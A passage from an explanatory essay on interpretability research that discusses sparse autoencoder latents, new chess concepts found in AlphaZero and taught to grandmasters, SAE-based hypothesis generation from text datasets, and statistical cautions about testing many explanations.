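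A second model trained on similar English web pages will share many accidental patterns with the first. A model trained mainly on German would be a better test, because "Beethoven" is spelled the same in German but the words for frustration are different. If the overlap appeared in that model too, shared English spelling could not explain it.

Gong and colleagues present the Beethoven idea as a hypothesis and leave these tests to others. They also acknowledge that SAE latents vary with the size and settings of the dictionary, so an artefact of the SAE remains a serious alternative explanation.

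### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

Researchers have developed a hypothesis about machine knowledge much further in chess. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games, so its concepts can't have come from human writing. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's activations. Anyone looking for new concepts therefore has to separate them from the familiar ones.

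Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. These were positions where the program had learned something late in training. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines from its search. They looked for a vector v with few nonzero entries such that v · z⁺ₜ is higher than v · z⁻ₜ at every *t*, where z⁺ₜ is the activation after *t* moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in an inferior one. Such a vector may represent something that the preferred plan increases. They also searched for vectors with the opposite pattern, to find things that a plan avoids.

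Schut and colleagues next tested whether another program could learn from the candidates. They collected positions that fitted each vector and looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then trained the earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on others. It improved more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the gain didn't come merely from having a stronger teacher.

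A further filter was meant to select concepts new to people. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed another 27.1%, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates. The comparison is somewhat biased towards novelty because the vectors came from AlphaZero's games.

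They then tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
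|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Given those counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is still good evidence of an improvement, but much weaker than it would be with the published standard error.

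It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The experiment with programs included a comparison group trained on random positions, but the one with grandmasters did not. A follow-up could include puzzles for concepts that a player hadn't studied. If the player improved equally on those, the training had taught a general habit of looking for counterintuitive moves rather than a particular concept.

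Schut and colleagues also had trouble saying what the concepts were. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the king by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it. They admit that it isn't obvious what the examples of another concept have in common. The grandmaster who studied that concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

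A test that required a short, accurate description would probably have rejected both concepts. People seem to have learned from examples at least some of what words could not convey, although two extra puzzles are very thin evidence for any single concept. This supports the idea that a person can learn to understand a unit without being able to describe it.

A poor match with human concepts would not have been enough to show that a model had learned new ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that the early layers of a grandmaster-level chess model encode human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, while deeper layers fall to 50–65%. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". But accuracy could also fall because those layers have discarded information they no longer need, or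 store it in a form the test can't detect. Schut and colleagues have better evidence of new concepts because they showed that someone else could learn from those concepts.

Chess also makes it unusually easy to check whether an idea is correct, because the rules determine whether a plan works and AlphaZero evaluates plans far more accurately than any person. In medicine or history, if people's answers matched the model's, that would show only that they had learned to agree with it.

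### Hypotheses generated from text

SAEs can also suggest hypotheses about data, such as why readers click on one headline and not another. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on embeddings of whole texts, selected the latents that best predicted an outcome, and had GPT-4o describe each latent from texts that activate it strongly and others that activate it weakly. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks.

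The method depends on how closely the description matches the latent. Let Z be 1 when the latent is active and Ẑ be 1 when the text fits the description. The outcome Y lies between 0 and 1. The latent's predictive power is

S(Z) = |average Y when Z = 1 − average Y when Z = 0|

and S(Ẑ) is the same for the description. Movva and colleagues proved that

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

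Precision here is how often the latent is active when the text fits the description, and recall is how often the text fits the description when the latent is active. Suppose the latent is active on 10% of texts, the description also fits 10% of texts, precision and recall are both 0.85, and S(Z) is 0.30. The right-hand side is 0.15/0.9, or 0.17, so the description has a predictive power of at least 0.13. If precision and recall are only 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.44 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

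Many real effects are much smaller than 0.30, so even a good description can fail to preserve them. Movva and colleagues therefore tested the descriptions themselves on texts they had set aside.

| Outcome | Texts for training | Texts set aside for testing | Examples of hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two headlines got more clicks | 8,800 pairs | 4,400 pairs | Surprise or shock helps; a direct question to the reader hurts |
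| Party of a speaker in the US Congress | 114,000 | 12,000 | Republicans discuss illegal immigration; Democrats criticise tax breaks for the wealthy |
| Rating in a restaurant review | 200,000 | 10,000 | Plans to return go with high ratings; food safety problems go with low ones |

Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant on the new texts. None of the three other methods produced more than 24 significant hypotheses. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 3. Movva and colleagues also report hypotheses about headlines and about Congress that earlier detailed studies had missed.

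A significant hypothesis can still be misleading about causes. Suppose Democrats give 80 speeches on health and 20 on defence, while Republicans give 20 on health and 80 on defence. A phrase appears in 40% of the Democrats' health speeches and 5% of their defence speeches. For Republicans, the figures are 50% and 10%. Republicans use the phrase more often on both subjects, yet it appears in 33 Democratic speeches and 18 Republican ones. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates (2026)* adapts the selection step so that researchers can account for background variables such as the subject of a speech.

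The headline data have an advantage here because the website randomly showed readers one of two headlines for the same article. Differences between articles or readers therefore can't explain why one headline got more clicks. But two headlines usually differ in several ways, so a mention of surprise may come with other changes that also attract clicks. To isolate the effect of surprise, an experimenter would have to write pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they mention it.

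In this method, the embeddings provide a concept such as surprise, and the labelled headlines provide its link to clicks. That link isn't stored in the language model in the same sense as an association between Beethoven and frustration would be. The method can find a true association between a readable concept and an outcome even if the model that produced the embeddings never used that association.

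### Unknown answers and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) use results like these in *Position* to defend SAEs against a series of disappointing tests. On 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on SAE latents did no better than those built on the model's own activations. In a separate study of 500 concepts, simple methods such as prompting beat SAEs at both detection and steering. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority after results of this kind.

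All these tasks begin with a concept the researcher already has, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are at a natural disadvantage on such tasks. Latents are computed from the activation, so together they can't contain more information about the concept than the activation does. But a researcher who doesn't know which concept to look for can't train a classifier for it. An SAE provides a long list of candidates, and the researcher can pick out those that predict the outcome.

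This is a good argument for using SAEs to generate candidates, but its scope is narrower than the word "unknown" suggests. Peng and colleagues mean that the researcher doesn't know in advance which concept answers the question. The concept itself may be familiar, as surprise is. The hypotheses are therefore mostly new combinations of human concepts, while Schut and colleagues were looking for concepts that people lacked. The method will also tend to miss ideas that are hard to put into words, because a language model has to write out each hypothesis.

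Success at this task also does not show that the latents are real features of the model. A dictionary with partly random directions could produce many readable candidates, some of which would predict clicks. Comparing such a dictionary with a fully trained one on the same headlines would show how much the learned directions contribute.

A method that proposes hundreds of hypotheses has hundreds of chances to be wrong, so *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data (2025)* argues for pairing such methods with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses.

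### The objection that people can explain anything

Sceptics can reply that an inventive person can explain any pattern, so a procedure that starts from odd patterns will produce fanciful explanations. For example, one of Gong and colleagues' pairs links "New Guinea" to file formats and compression, and both annotators called it unrelated. An explanation is easy to find, though, because PNG is both a common abbreviation for Papua New Guinea and a compressed image format. That explanation is neat, but it was found without an experiment and may be wrong.

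A useful first check is how often the same ingenuity produces a good story for pairs that barely overlap. In the matched comparison, GPT-5-mini preferred the overlapping pair 64.3% of the time and the other pair 35.7%, so its preference changes the odds by a factor of only 1.8. People might do better or worse, which the same design would measure. If they found equally good stories for both kinds of pair, their stories would be no evidence.

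Testing more explanations also makes it more likely that a false one will pass. An AI agent could easily propose 20 explanations for one pair and test each at the 5% threshold. If all 20 were false and the tests were independent, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one passed. Researchers should therefore report how many explanations they tried, and retest the best one on data they didn't use to choose it.

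If the shared abbreviation "PNG" causes the overlap, the latent for file formats should overlap less with latents for Fiji or Samoa than with the one for New Guinea. Pythia-70M is also small enough to retrain on text that uses a different name for the image format, which should reduce the overlap. Other shared abbreviations should have the same effect. "MS" stands for both Microsoft and multiple sclerosis, so latents for those two should overlap more than latents for Microsoft and Parkinson's disease. If they don't, the abbreviation becomes a much less convincing explanation for the New Guinea overlap too.
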